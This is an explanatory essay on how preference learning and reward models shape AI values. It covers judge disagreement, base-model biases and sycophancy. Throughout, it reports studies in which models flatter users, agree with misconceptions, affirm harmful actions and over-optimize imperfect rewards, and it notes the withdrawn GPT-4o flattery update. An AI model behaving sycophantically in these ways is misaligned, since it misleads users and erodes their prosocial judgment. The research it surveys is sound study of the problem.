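A reward model gives each answer one score even when judges disagree about it. InstructGPT's contractors disagreed in about a quarter of their comparisons. Some of this disagreement presumably came from carelessness, but some may have come from different values.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects judges' choices but isn't in the reward model's input, such as the judge's identity. It gives the hypothetical example of an assistant that helps high school students apply to college and learns from its users' choices. Most users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US program that helps low-income students pay for college. But the information could be very important to the low-income minority.

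The table adds some invented numbers to their example.

| | Wealthier students | Low-income students | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of judges | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Benefit of mentioning the grant | −1 | +20 | +3.2 on average |
| Choose the answer that mentions it | 0% | 100% | 20% |

The answer that mentions the grant does more good than harm on average but loses 80% of its comparisons, so its score relative to the other answer is log(0.2/0.8), or −1.39. If the reference model mentions the grant half the time, preference optimization lowers this to 20% when β is 1. When β is 0.2, the rate falls to 0.1%, and the assistant would almost never tell low-income students about the grant.

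Collecting more comparisons wouldn't help, because low-income students would make the same choices if their benefit were 2,000 instead of 20. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there is hidden context, no method can always recover even the order of the average benefits from comparisons alone. They also warn against simply giving more weight to strong preferences, because a small group with extreme views could then have too much influence.

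When there are more than two answers, the reward model's ranking also depends on which other answers the judges see. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, the reward model ranks answers by their average win rate against the alternatives, which is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count.

Suppose 60% of judges prefer a blunt answer about white lies to a tactful one, and a tactful one to an evasive one. The other 40% rank tactful first, evasive second and blunt last. If judges compare only the blunt and tactful answers, blunt wins 60% of the time. If they compare all three in pairs, blunt still wins 60% of its comparisons, but tactful wins 70%, the average of 40% against blunt and 100% against evasive. Adding the evasive answer moves the tactful one into first place, even though every judge considers the evasive answer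 worse than the tactful one.

Judges can also have a reason to lie about their preferences. If the majority in this example claimed to prefer evasion to tact, the tactful answer's average would fall to 40%, and their favorite, the blunt answer, would come first.

The judges' instructions can be hidden context too. Half of the HH-RLHF comparisons record which answer was more helpful and honest, and the other half record which was less harmful, but a reward model trained on both halves gets no label showing which instructions the judge followed. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on the combined data, then tested them with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

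| Comparisons used for training | Scores the harmful answer to a jailbreak higher | Agrees with judges about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Harmful answers to jailbreaks often look more helpful than refusals, and in the combined reward model, helpfulness sometimes outweighed harm. The researchers trained models to predict a range of scores for each answer, with a wider range where judges' choices conflicted. Scoring each answer near the bottom of its range penalizes those that are good by one standard and terrible by another. With the better of two versions, the harmful answer scored higher for only 13.4% of jailbreaks, and agreement about helpfulness was 66.2%.

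### Who does the judging

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) provides data for studying how preferences vary between people. In late 2023, the researchers recruited 1,500 participants born in 75 countries. Each participant completed a survey about their background and values, then talked with language models, sometimes about personal values or controversial subjects. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The ratings therefore record how much better one answer seemed to a participant than another, although people may use the scale differently.

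The models' ranking depended on who rated them and on the subject of the conversation. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than it did overall, and a small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia. Zephyr, a small open model, did well in controversial conversations but poorly when participants could talk about anything. Some of these shifts may be due to chance, because rankings based on 100 random people were also noisy.

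Kirk and colleagues found groups of nearly identical questions from people of different backgrounds, such as "Does God exist?" from seven religious and seven nonreligious participants. Preferences still varied when the question was the same, so different interests don't fully explain the disagreement.

They then simulated a small panel choosing one model for everyone, using the participants who represented the US population. A panel of 100 men tended to choose models that the population liked less than those chosen by a representative panel. A panel of 100 white people chose models that the population liked more on average than a representative panel's choices, but that were worse for people who weren't white. No panel could have satisfied everyone, since even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favorite among four.

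PRISM is more diverse than most preference data, but all its participants spoke English and did paid online tasks, and they were disproportionately white, Western and educated. The rankings are out of date because every model in the study is from 2023 or earlier. They also compare whole models, which differ in much more than their values.

Some disagreements between judges have little to do with values. Movva and colleagues compared individual judges in Community Alignment and found that they divided most over whether an answer used paragraphs or bulleted lists. Most judges preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. A developer could adapt an assistant to each user's taste in formatting with little risk, but adapting it to each user's political views might leave users hearing only what they already believe.

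### What the base model adds

The reward model's scores would depend partly on the language model it was built from even if all judges agreed, as the preferences for "Love" and "Freedom" suggest. Christian and colleagues measured such differences in ten public reward models, four built on Gemma 2 and six on the Llama 3 family. They used a psychological distinction between *agency*, which concerns individual goals, and *communion*, which concerns relationships. "Freedom", "success" and "ability" are agency words, and "love", "family" and "friendship" are communion words.

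The researchers asked for the best or worst thing in the world in 54 slightly different ways. They had the reward models score each word in a standard psychological word list as an answer, then ranked the words by score. For the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed for the worst thing, as we would expect if the scores reflected values rather than a tendency to score certain words highly whatever the question.

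The difference was moderate. On average, the ten highest-scoring words for the Gemma-based models included five about communion (relationships) and none about agency (individual goals). For the Llama-based models, the averages were 3.7 and 2.3, so they favored agency only by comparison with the Gemma-based models.

A second word list covered the five moral concerns that Yu and colleagues had looked for inside language models. When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity went in the same direction for both questions, which makes them harder to interpret as values.

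Three of the four Gemma-based reward models had 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion, so size could have contributed to these results. Christian and colleagues therefore also examined a small Gemma and a small Llama language model. The difference between agency and communion already existed in these models' word probabilities, both right after pretraining and after their developers' fine-tuning.

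The researchers extended this to other sizes by treating the log ratio between two models' probabilities as a reward, as DPO does. They calculated this reward for turning a Gemma model into a Llama model, giving little weight to words that neither was likely to produce. The reward was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love" in all 21 combinations of fine-tuned Gemma and Llama models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The gap generally grew with model size.

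The most direct evidence comes from reward models that the researchers trained themselves. They started from versions of Gemma and Llama with 2 and 3 billion parameters and used the same comparisons and settings for both. In one experiment, with about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models narrowed for roughly the first third of training, as the Gemma model's scores for words such as "choice" and the Llama model's scores for words such as "families" rose. After that, the gap stayed about the same size.

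In other experiments, the researchers varied the number of comparisons from 13,000 to 106,000. More data reduced the gap between the Gemma and Llama reward models, and the researchers estimate that closing it takes about 100,000 comparisons or more. But a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen favored communion even more than the Gemma one did, and its gap with the other two remained after about 100,000 comparisons.

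Public reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also showed a large gap between Gemma and Llama. The reward models' developers had used a method designed to preserve the original language model's ability to write, which may also have preserved its values. Christian and colleagues adjusted only a small set of added weights in their own training, so training the entire model might reduce the gap faster. However, they cite Murthy and colleagues (2026), who also found that differences between base models narrowed but did not disappear during preference training.

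One-word answers make it possible to score every candidate, but they are a serious limitation because people rarely ask an assistant for the greatest thing ever in one word. Movva and colleagues criticize an earlier study that used the same method because it's unclear whether its results extend to realistic prompts. Christian and colleagues reply that the earlier study found similar patterns in answers of up to nine tokens, but nine tokens is still much shorter than a paragraph of advice. A reward model that prefers the word "Freedom" might not prefer advice to take a job far from one's family. A better test would use reward models trained on the same comparisons to score full answers to such dilemmas.

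### What a score stands for

A reward model's score predicts which answer judges would prefer. It reflects the judges' tastes, the form of the answers and the base model's tendencies, and we can't tell from a high score for a moral answer which of these influences produced it. This matters because each requires a different correction.

When the judges' choices are the problem, a developer can change the labels, though this replaces the users' judgment with the developer's. Movva and colleagues reversed the 1,000 LMArena comparisons in which users had most clearly preferred unsafe content to a refusal. A reward model trained on the original data picked the safe answer in 8.9% of cases on a safety test where guessing would give 25%. A model trained on the changed data picked it in 46.2% of cases, with no measurable loss in other abilities.

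To address problems with form, Bharadwaj and colleagues added comparisons in which the losing answer contained an unwanted feature such as jargon. This reduced their reward models' average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. Most of the improvement was in vagueness and jargon. Disagreement about lists rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the original models' preference for lists was already close to people's and the added comparisons reduced it too much.

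Neither correction is aimed at the base model's leanings. A developer can detect those by training reward models from different base models on the same comparisons, as Christian and colleagues did. Any differences in the scores probably come from the base models. A preference that the reward models share may come from the judges, or from something the base models learned from similar text.

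## What optimizing for approval removes and what it magnifies

A reward model's scores affect an assistant only when a developer uses them to train it or to choose among its answers. The simplest way to choose is best-of-N sampling, in which the assistant writes N answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. A larger N selects more strongly for high scores, much as a smaller β does in preference optimization. Whether used for training or for choosing answers, the same scores can remove one moral failing and magnify another, as with cruelty and flattery in the novel example.

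### Failings that judges reject

Optimizing for approval works best against conduct that judges reliably reject. Whether judges reject compliance with harmful requests depends on their instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on harmlessness comparisons and another on helpfulness comparisons. Optimizing an assistant against the first should make it refuse jailbreaks, while using the second would offer almost no protection.

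Optimization can also reduce sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had an early Claude model write up to 32 answers per prompt and picked the best with the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. When the reward model had more answers to choose from, the selected answers followed users' guesses less and repeated fewer of the users' mistakes about who wrote a famous poem.

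To study when this happens, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, for example by having the user suggest a wrong answer while admitting to being unsure. For each prompt, they collected 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. On 60 to 70% of the prompts, the corrections had the higher average score. Best-of-N sampling on prompts like these made sycophantic answers rarer as N grew.

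Recent assistants differ widely in how sycophantic they are. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) sent 14 models about 3,300 messages designed to elicit agreement and counted how often each model went along with a claim it should have challenged. The rates ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, and some Claude models were close to zero. Developers of such assistants commonly use preference optimization, so it evidently doesn't have to make a model sycophantic. Putting a one-paragraph user profile before the message raised the rate in all 14 models, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The users and their messages were synthetic, so these figures don't measure how often sycophancy occurs in real conversations.

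### Why judges sometimes choose agreement

Sharma and colleagues also studied what predicts a judge's choice. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. A statistical model given only these features predicted 71.3% of the judges' choices on new pairs, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed an answer's chances of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

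A mild preference for agreement matters most when the truth is hard to recognize. To test this, the researchers collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. For 95% of the misconceptions, Claude 2's reward model scored a persuasive, sycophantic answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

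Human judges also tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These judges were not the users who had stated the misconceptions, and they weren't allowed to look anything up. Some may have shared the mistaken belief, and others may have found the wrong answer convincing. Flattery is therefore only part of the problem, because judges can reward agreement by accident even when they have no wish to hear it.

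Better-informed judges should make fewer of these mistakes. Sharma and colleagues estimated the gain from replacing the reward model with an ideal judge that always prefers the truth. They instructed a model to be sycophantic and sampled 4,096 answers for each misconception. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the answers that Claude 2's reward model selected were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for the ideal judge. The ideal judge presumably selected a sycophantic answer only when none of the 4,096 answers corrected the user.

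An easier remedy was to begin each conversation the reward model read with a user's request for truthful answers and the assistant's agreement to provide them. The answers selected using its scores were then less sycophantic, although the result was still far from that of the ideal judge.

### From biased scores to a sycophantic model

On the other 30 to 40% of prompts in Shapira and colleagues' test, agreeing answers scored higher on average. Best-of-N sampling made sycophancy more common on these prompts, so the same procedure had opposite effects depending on which kind of answer scored higher. A model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic overall than its supervised counterpart.

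According to the analysis, this bias in the scores can come only from comparisons between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. If judges like agreement whichever side the user takes, the reward model learns to reward agreement itself, even when the judges favor no particular opinion. Balancing the data between the two sides of a debate won't prevent this.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that judges may find agreement more supportive, or may share the user's mistake. Shared mistakes should matter most when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers. They therefore conjecture that using separate judges would make models less sycophantic, but they haven't tested this.

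The method of optimization also matters. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to praise texts that users said they liked and to repeat users' mistakes about poems. Best-of-N sampling with the same reward model made this repetition of mistakes less common. Sharma and colleagues conclude that a reward model's effect depends on how developers use it, including the prompts they train on.

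The best-known case in a product is a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts. Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation that training had given too much weight to short-term preference signals. These signals record what users think of an answer soon after reading it, often before they know whether the advice was good. The explanation fits the formal analysis, but it is OpenAI's account of its own mistake and doesn't isolate the cause as an experiment would.

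### Over-optimization and a corrected reward

When a score measures quality imperfectly, raising the score improves quality at first and later harms it, which researchers call over-optimization. Sharma and colleagues cite 2022 work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton as evidence that reward models are vulnerable to this.

The example of the unready novel shows how the reward model's average score and the average real value diverge. Suppose an honest answer has a real value of 1 to the novelist, a flattering answer 0 and a cruel answer −2. The table compares the two averages.

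| Optimization | Average score | Average real value |
|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | −0.17 | 0.40 |
| β = 1 | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| β = 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| No penalty | 0.41 | 0 |

The early gain comes from removing cruelty, which is bad for the novelist and unpopular with judges. After that, the score can rise only if flattery replaces honesty. The real value is highest when β is about 1.4, but a developer who watches only the score has no reason to stop there. To find the best β, the developer needs a measure of quality that doesn't share the judges' bias.

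Shapira and colleagues instead propose correcting the reward by subtracting a penalty from the score of every answer that endorses a user's false belief. The penalty is just large enough to keep such answers from becoming more common than they were in the reference model. They prove that, of all the ways to meet this condition, their method stays closest to the result of ordinary preference optimization.

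In the example, when β is 0.2, a penalty of about 0.44 keeps flattery at 30%. Cruelty still disappears, so honesty rises to 70%, and the average real value is 0.70, higher than any average in the table.

Shapira and colleagues derived this correction mathematically but haven't trained a model with it. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and found that best-of-N sampling then yielded fewer sycophantic answers. It isn't yet clear how much such a penalty would reduce the usual benefit of preference optimization.

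The penalty also requires a reliable way to detect agreement, but users often imply their beliefs without stating them. A strongly optimized model may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. The developer must also know when a user is wrong, which is feasible for trivia but much harder for a quarrel between friends.

### Sycophancy learned through imitation

Keeping sycophancy at the reference model's level doesn't help much if the reference model is already sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues noticed some sycophancy in Claude 2 before its reinforcement learning began. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that most sycophancy usually comes from the training stages before reinforcement learning.

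The researchers tested three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters after each stage of training. The first test measured how often models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one when challenged on math and medical questions. In the second, users described their opinions and asked the model to take a side. The score was how often the model agreed with the user, so 50% would be neutral. The third measured social sycophancy in advice, such as validating users or accepting their framing of a problem. Higher scores mean more sycophancy.

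| Test | Model | Base model | After SFT | After preference optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning correct answers | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% |
| Matching users' opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% |
| Social sycophancy | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
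| | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

Preference optimization raised sycophancy in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The largest increases in social sycophancy came earlier, between the base model and the end of SFT. OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose by another 11.7 points in a final round of reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards, which didn't involve preferences.

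Yang and colleagues also looked for the source in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activity associated with agreeing with users, then measured how strongly training examples activated it. Average activation was similar for SFT and preference data in two of the three model families, but SFT included 7 to 43 times as many examples. The four datasets with the highest activation in each family were all from SFT.

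Counting examples is a crude way to compare the stages, because a demonstration and a comparison affect a model differently. In all three families, the winning answers in the preference data activated this direction more than the losing ones, so the comparisons did favor it. The results still count against blaming preference optimization for most sycophancy, at least in these small models.

But comparisons may have affected the demonstrations too. Models from leading developers wrote a sizable portion of the SFT data, and those models had already gone through preference optimization. If the judges used in that process rewarded agreement, the open models could have learned to agree by imitating the developers' models. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure this influence because those developers don't publish their training recipes.

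### Siding with the user

Sycophancy becomes a moral failing when someone asks whether they have treated another person badly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged that the poster was at fault in all 2,000 disputes, but the models affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of them on average.

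The Decoder describes an example from the study in which someone asked whether it was wrong to leave their trash hanging on a tree in a park without trash cans. The top human reply was that visitors to such a park are supposed to take their trash home. GPT-4o answered that it wasn't wrong, praised the person's intention to clean up, and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

The human affirmation rate on these posts is zero because the researchers selected only posts where the human verdict went against the poster. General requests for advice allow a fairer comparison. Humans endorsed the advice seeker's action in 39% of cases, and the models' rate was 48% higher on average. The human answers came from popular Reddit replies and professional columnists, and probably reflect American norms (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint). The models also endorsed 47% of actions that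 the researchers had chosen as harmful, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

A model can side with both parties to the same dispute. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) includes the case of someone who got angry at their mother for going out for drinks without making dinner. A model that tells both the child and the mother that they did nothing wrong is judging the dispute inconsistently. Checking for this inconsistency can reveal sycophancy even when nobody knows who was right.

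Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute and read an answer that either supported them or told them they were wrong. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The table compares participants who received sycophantic answers with those who received critical ones.

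| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, different styles of answer | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, answer labeled as human or AI | +43% | −21% |
| Real dispute, live chat | +25% | −10% |

When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read critical answers apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read sycophantic ones. Telling participants that an answer came from an AI didn't reduce its effect. Without a neutral condition, we can't tell how much of the difference came from each kind of answer. The experiments also measured intentions shortly after one interaction, and those intentions may not predict what people later do.

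Participants rated the sycophantic answers 9 to 15% higher in quality, had more trust in the model that gave them, and were more willing to use it again. A model trained on these users' ratings would have learned to give answers that make them less likely to apologize. The other person in the dispute also has a stake in the advice but does not rate it.

### Whether preference data reward taking sides

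Users' ratings in an experiment don't establish what the judges in actual training data prefer. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a related project by some of the same researchers, found that preference datasets do reward social sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that the difference between winning and losing answers was small, and that agreement is often appropriate because a user may be right.

To separate the two cases, they had a language model label the claims in users' messages and score how strongly each answer agreed with them. Its judgments of whether an answer was sycophantic matched human reviewers' about 92% of the time. The table shows how often the winning answer agreed with the user more than the losing answer did, minus how often it agreed less, in percentage points. Chatbot Arena is the former name of LMArena.

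| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The judges' overall preference for agreement was weak and partly justified. But the Chatbot Arena votes favored agreement even more when a user's moral claim was invalid. Visitors to that site judge answers to their own questions, which may make them less willing to reward criticism. In Community Alignment, judges from five countries rejected answers that agreed with invalid moral claims slightly more often than they chose them. The datasets also differ in their questions and in the models that wrote the answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the judges.

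Appropriate agreement can also cause problems in training, because if users are right in most of the comparisons, a reward model may learn to favor agreement in general, even with users who are wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend balancing the data by whether users' claims are valid. They audited the comparisons but did not train models on them, so it is unknown how much balancing would help.

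### AI judges and written values

Shapira and colleagues consider their results an argument for feedback based on explicit rules or AI oversight, because an AI judge need not share human judges' biases. But a written principle can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Although the instructions didn't mention sycophancy, the rubric for supportiveness penalized answers that challenged the user's position, and the one for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong.

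The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a small Llama model on scores from an AI judge with these rubrics. For each of 20 values, one rubric emphasized the value and another emphasized its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, models trained to express the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained on the opposites and 37.9% for a model trained with a neutral judge.

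The gap between the opposing rubrics grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps to 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000, so more optimization magnified a bias that came from the wording of the instructions. The effect was modest, and the researchers had deliberately selected values likely to produce it. With 20 randomly chosen values, the gaps went in both directions.

Rubrics that emphasized the opposite values lowered sycophancy by only about one point relative to the neutral judge. Emphasizing the opposite of empathy would also be a strange way to improve moral advice. A more sensible rubric would ask for empathy and say that empathy doesn't require agreeing with the user, but the experiment didn't include one.

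### Variety in moral answers

Preference optimization often makes a model's answers less varied. This seems worrying for moral questions, since thoughtful people often disagree about them and a model that always gives one answer may hide the alternatives.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, tested whether training should protect this variety. They used MoReBench, a set of moral dilemmas with human-written rubrics. One part contains everyday dilemmas, and the other asks for reasoning within a particular philosophical theory, such as utilitarianism. Because GPT-5 was too expensive to use as the judge throughout training, they trained a small model to imitate its rubric scores. The small model agreed with GPT-5 on 87% of judgments in the everyday part and 69% in the theory part.

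The table compares four methods that aim for the highest average reward (PPO, GRPO, REINFORCE++ and DAPO) with FlowRL, which aims to make each answer's probability grow with its reward. Under FlowRL, several good answers to a question should all remain likely. The table gives scores for a Qwen model and a Llama model, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Training | Qwen, everyday | Qwen, theories | Llama, everyday | Llama, theories |
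|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| PPO | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| GRPO | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| REINFORCE++ | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| DAPO | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| FlowRL | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.72 |

All five methods improved the scores considerably, and DAPO did best every time, so seeking variety wasn't necessary for a high score. But FlowRL came second in three of the four columns, ahead of most of the methods that only maximize reward. DAPO's lead may come as much from its other technical improvements as from not seeking variety. If the small judge also graded the final answers, some of the gains could also be over-optimization.

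Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to the similarity of the best answers. They collected 500 high-scoring answers to each of several questions and mapped them by meaning. In the six cases they present, the high-scoring answers to math problems formed several separate groups, while those to moral dilemmas clustered together. One dilemma concerned a fashion blogger under pressure to praise a poor-quality dress in return for career opportunities. They show six answers to it from three training methods, including FlowRL. All six list the considerations, weigh two options, and recommend an honest but constructive review along with a private message to the brand.

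That is good advice, and few readers would object to losing an answer that favors deceiving the blogger's followers. But the concentration may come from the rubrics rather than from morality itself. A rubric that rewards mentioning every stakeholder and offering a practical way forward will favor balanced compromises in any dilemma. Zhang and colleagues limit their conclusion to this kind of reward and say that other definitions of diversity, such as the representation of minorities, need separate study.

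We therefore can't tell from their experiment whether a model loses moral views that some people hold for good reasons. A more informative test would take a question such as whether to move an aging parent into a care home and score the model's answers on several rubrics written by people with different moral outlooks. If training on one rubric lowered the model's best scores on the others, the training would have removed answers that the writers of those other rubrics consider right.

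## Experiments that train the same values through both channels

Most of the evidence so far covers one channel at a time. The demonstrations that made GPT-4o misaligned contained insecure code, while the comparisons that rewarded agreement came from visitors to a chatbot website. A difference between the resulting models could therefore be due to the channel or the content. Three studies help separate these effects by teaching models similar content through imitation and through comparisons.

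### Recognizing the better answer

In an early comparison from 2021, Askell and colleagues trained language models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters on nine tasks. They trained some models to imitate good answers and others to score good answers above bad ones, then measured how accurately each kind could tell good answers from bad.

On the three tasks that involved ranking, such as ordering summaries by quality, models trained on comparisons did much better than models trained to imitate, and their lead tended to grow with model size. The two kinds of training gave about the same results on the other six tasks, which had only two labels, such as working or not working for a piece of code.

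Five of the nine tasks came from ETHICS, a collection of moral judgments, and four of those five had only two labels. The fifth asks which of two scenarios is more pleasant, which is as much a matter of taste as of ethics. So for moral questions, this study's evidence that comparisons have an advantage comes from a single dataset.

The difference between the two types of task makes sense because a ranking contains more information than a binary verdict. If an act can only be acceptable or unacceptable, a demonstration of the right verdict also rules out the wrong one, so a comparison adds nothing. But suppose a developer has five replies to the novelist with the unready book, ranging from excellent to useless. A model trained on demonstrations can learn from only the best reply, or it can learn to imitate all five, including the useless one. Training on comparisons uses all five replies,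 which form ten pairs, without teaching the model to write like the worst.

Askell and colleagues note that the distinction is loose, since code either passes its tests or fails, but it also varies in quality. The same is true of moral advice. "Is it wrong to lie to her?" may have a yes-or-no answer, but some correct replies are kinder, clearer or more honest than others. Comparisons could therefore improve an assistant's advice even if they do little to improve its verdicts.

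These tests measured how well models recognize good answers, not how well they give them. Askell and colleagues expected improvements in a reward model to produce roughly proportional improvements in the assistant. Later work on over-optimization gives a reason for caution, because training against a reward model also favors answers that it scores too highly.

### Stances during training

Bhatia and colleagues turned messages from the PRISM dataset into 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics, including immigration, abortion and the death penalty. At regular points during training, each model answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated how likely each answer was to support the topic, oppose it or stay neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92%.

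The experiments started with four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' stances quickly. Training the smallest Llama model on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points, and the probability was close to its peak after 9% of the training. Training the same base model on Alpaca raised neutral answers by only 1 point and support for immigration by 15 points.

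Both changes reflect the demonstrations. About 72% of the WildChat conversations on these topics were neutral, whereas 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat conversations, 62% were refusals and only 38% discussed several sides, so models trained on WildChat were largely copying GPT-3.5's reluctance to answer. Both datasets were meant mainly to teach models to follow instructions, but they also taught models how to handle political questions.

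Next, the researchers trained these models on comparisons from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback, a collection of answers with AI ratings. They used about 61,000 comparisons from each and tried three methods: PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that developers commonly use for RLHF; DPO; and SimPO, a simpler relative of DPO that has no reference model.

Bhatia and colleagues describe the resulting changes as minimal, but some were large enough for a user to notice. Training on UltraFeedback raised support for action on climate change by 27 points with SimPO and 20 with PPO, both more than the effect of Alpaca on support for immigration. DPO never changed a stance by more than 13 points on the three topics in their main results. Ordinary comparisons still usually moved stances less than WildChat had.

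### The value gap

The researchers attribute the small changes to a small *value gap* in ordinary comparisons, meaning that the preferred and rejected answers express similar values. They estimated the stances of both answers in each pair and found that the stances hardly differed in most pairs from HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. The answers differed more in length, tone and style.

Suppose two answers to a question about immigration are both neutral, and the judge prefers the one with a neat list. Training on this pair makes lists more likely but leaves the model's overall stance about the same, because it raises the probability of one neutral answer and lowers that of another.

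A small average gap doesn't guarantee that values will stay the same, though. Suppose only 2% of the 61,000 pairs (about 1,200) differ clearly in stance, and judges prefer the supportive answer in nearly all of them. An ideal reward model would still learn this preference in full, because the Bradley-Terry model depends on how often one side wins, not on how common such pairs are. With limited training, however, the rare pairs may have little effect. The value gap is therefore a better guide to how quickly a model's values will change than to where they would end up.

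To test their explanation, Bhatia and colleagues created comparisons with a large value gap. They collected 9,453 prompts from HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback on the 11 topics and had a large Qwen model write two answers to each, one supporting the topic and one opposing it. They then made two versions of the data, one that always marked the supportive answer as preferred and one that always marked the opposing answer as preferred.

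The table shows results for the small Llama model that was first trained on WildChat. Each figure is the percentage-point change in the probability of the stance that the comparisons rewarded.

| Topic | Rewarded stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Support | −1 | +84 | +43 |
| | Oppose | +1 | +90 | 0 |
| Immigration | Support | 0 | +53 | +15 |
| | Oppose | +8 | +46 | +2 |
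| Action on climate change | Support | +5 | +44 | +24 |
| | Oppose | +4 | +57 | +2 |
| Death penalty | Support | 0 | +30 | −1 |
| | Oppose | +14 | +81 | −1 |

With DPO, comparisons can replace the stance a model learned from demonstrations. A model that had mostly avoided the question of abortion came to support or oppose abortion almost every time, depending on which answer was marked as preferred. SimPO produced moderate changes toward support and almost none toward opposition, and PPO changed the model's stance little in either direction.

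Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to the penalty for straying from the reference model, and a smaller penalty did allow larger changes. They attribute SimPO's behavior to its fixed target, since the method changes the model little once the preferred answer leads the rejected one by a set margin.

They also conclude that DPO strengthens stances a model already leans toward and only partly moves it toward others. The formula for the optimum could explain this. If training multiplies the odds of a stance by nine, a probability of 50% rises to 90%, but a probability of 5% rises to only 32%. The immigration results fit this pattern, but on the other three topics in the table, DPO moved the model further toward opposition than toward support.

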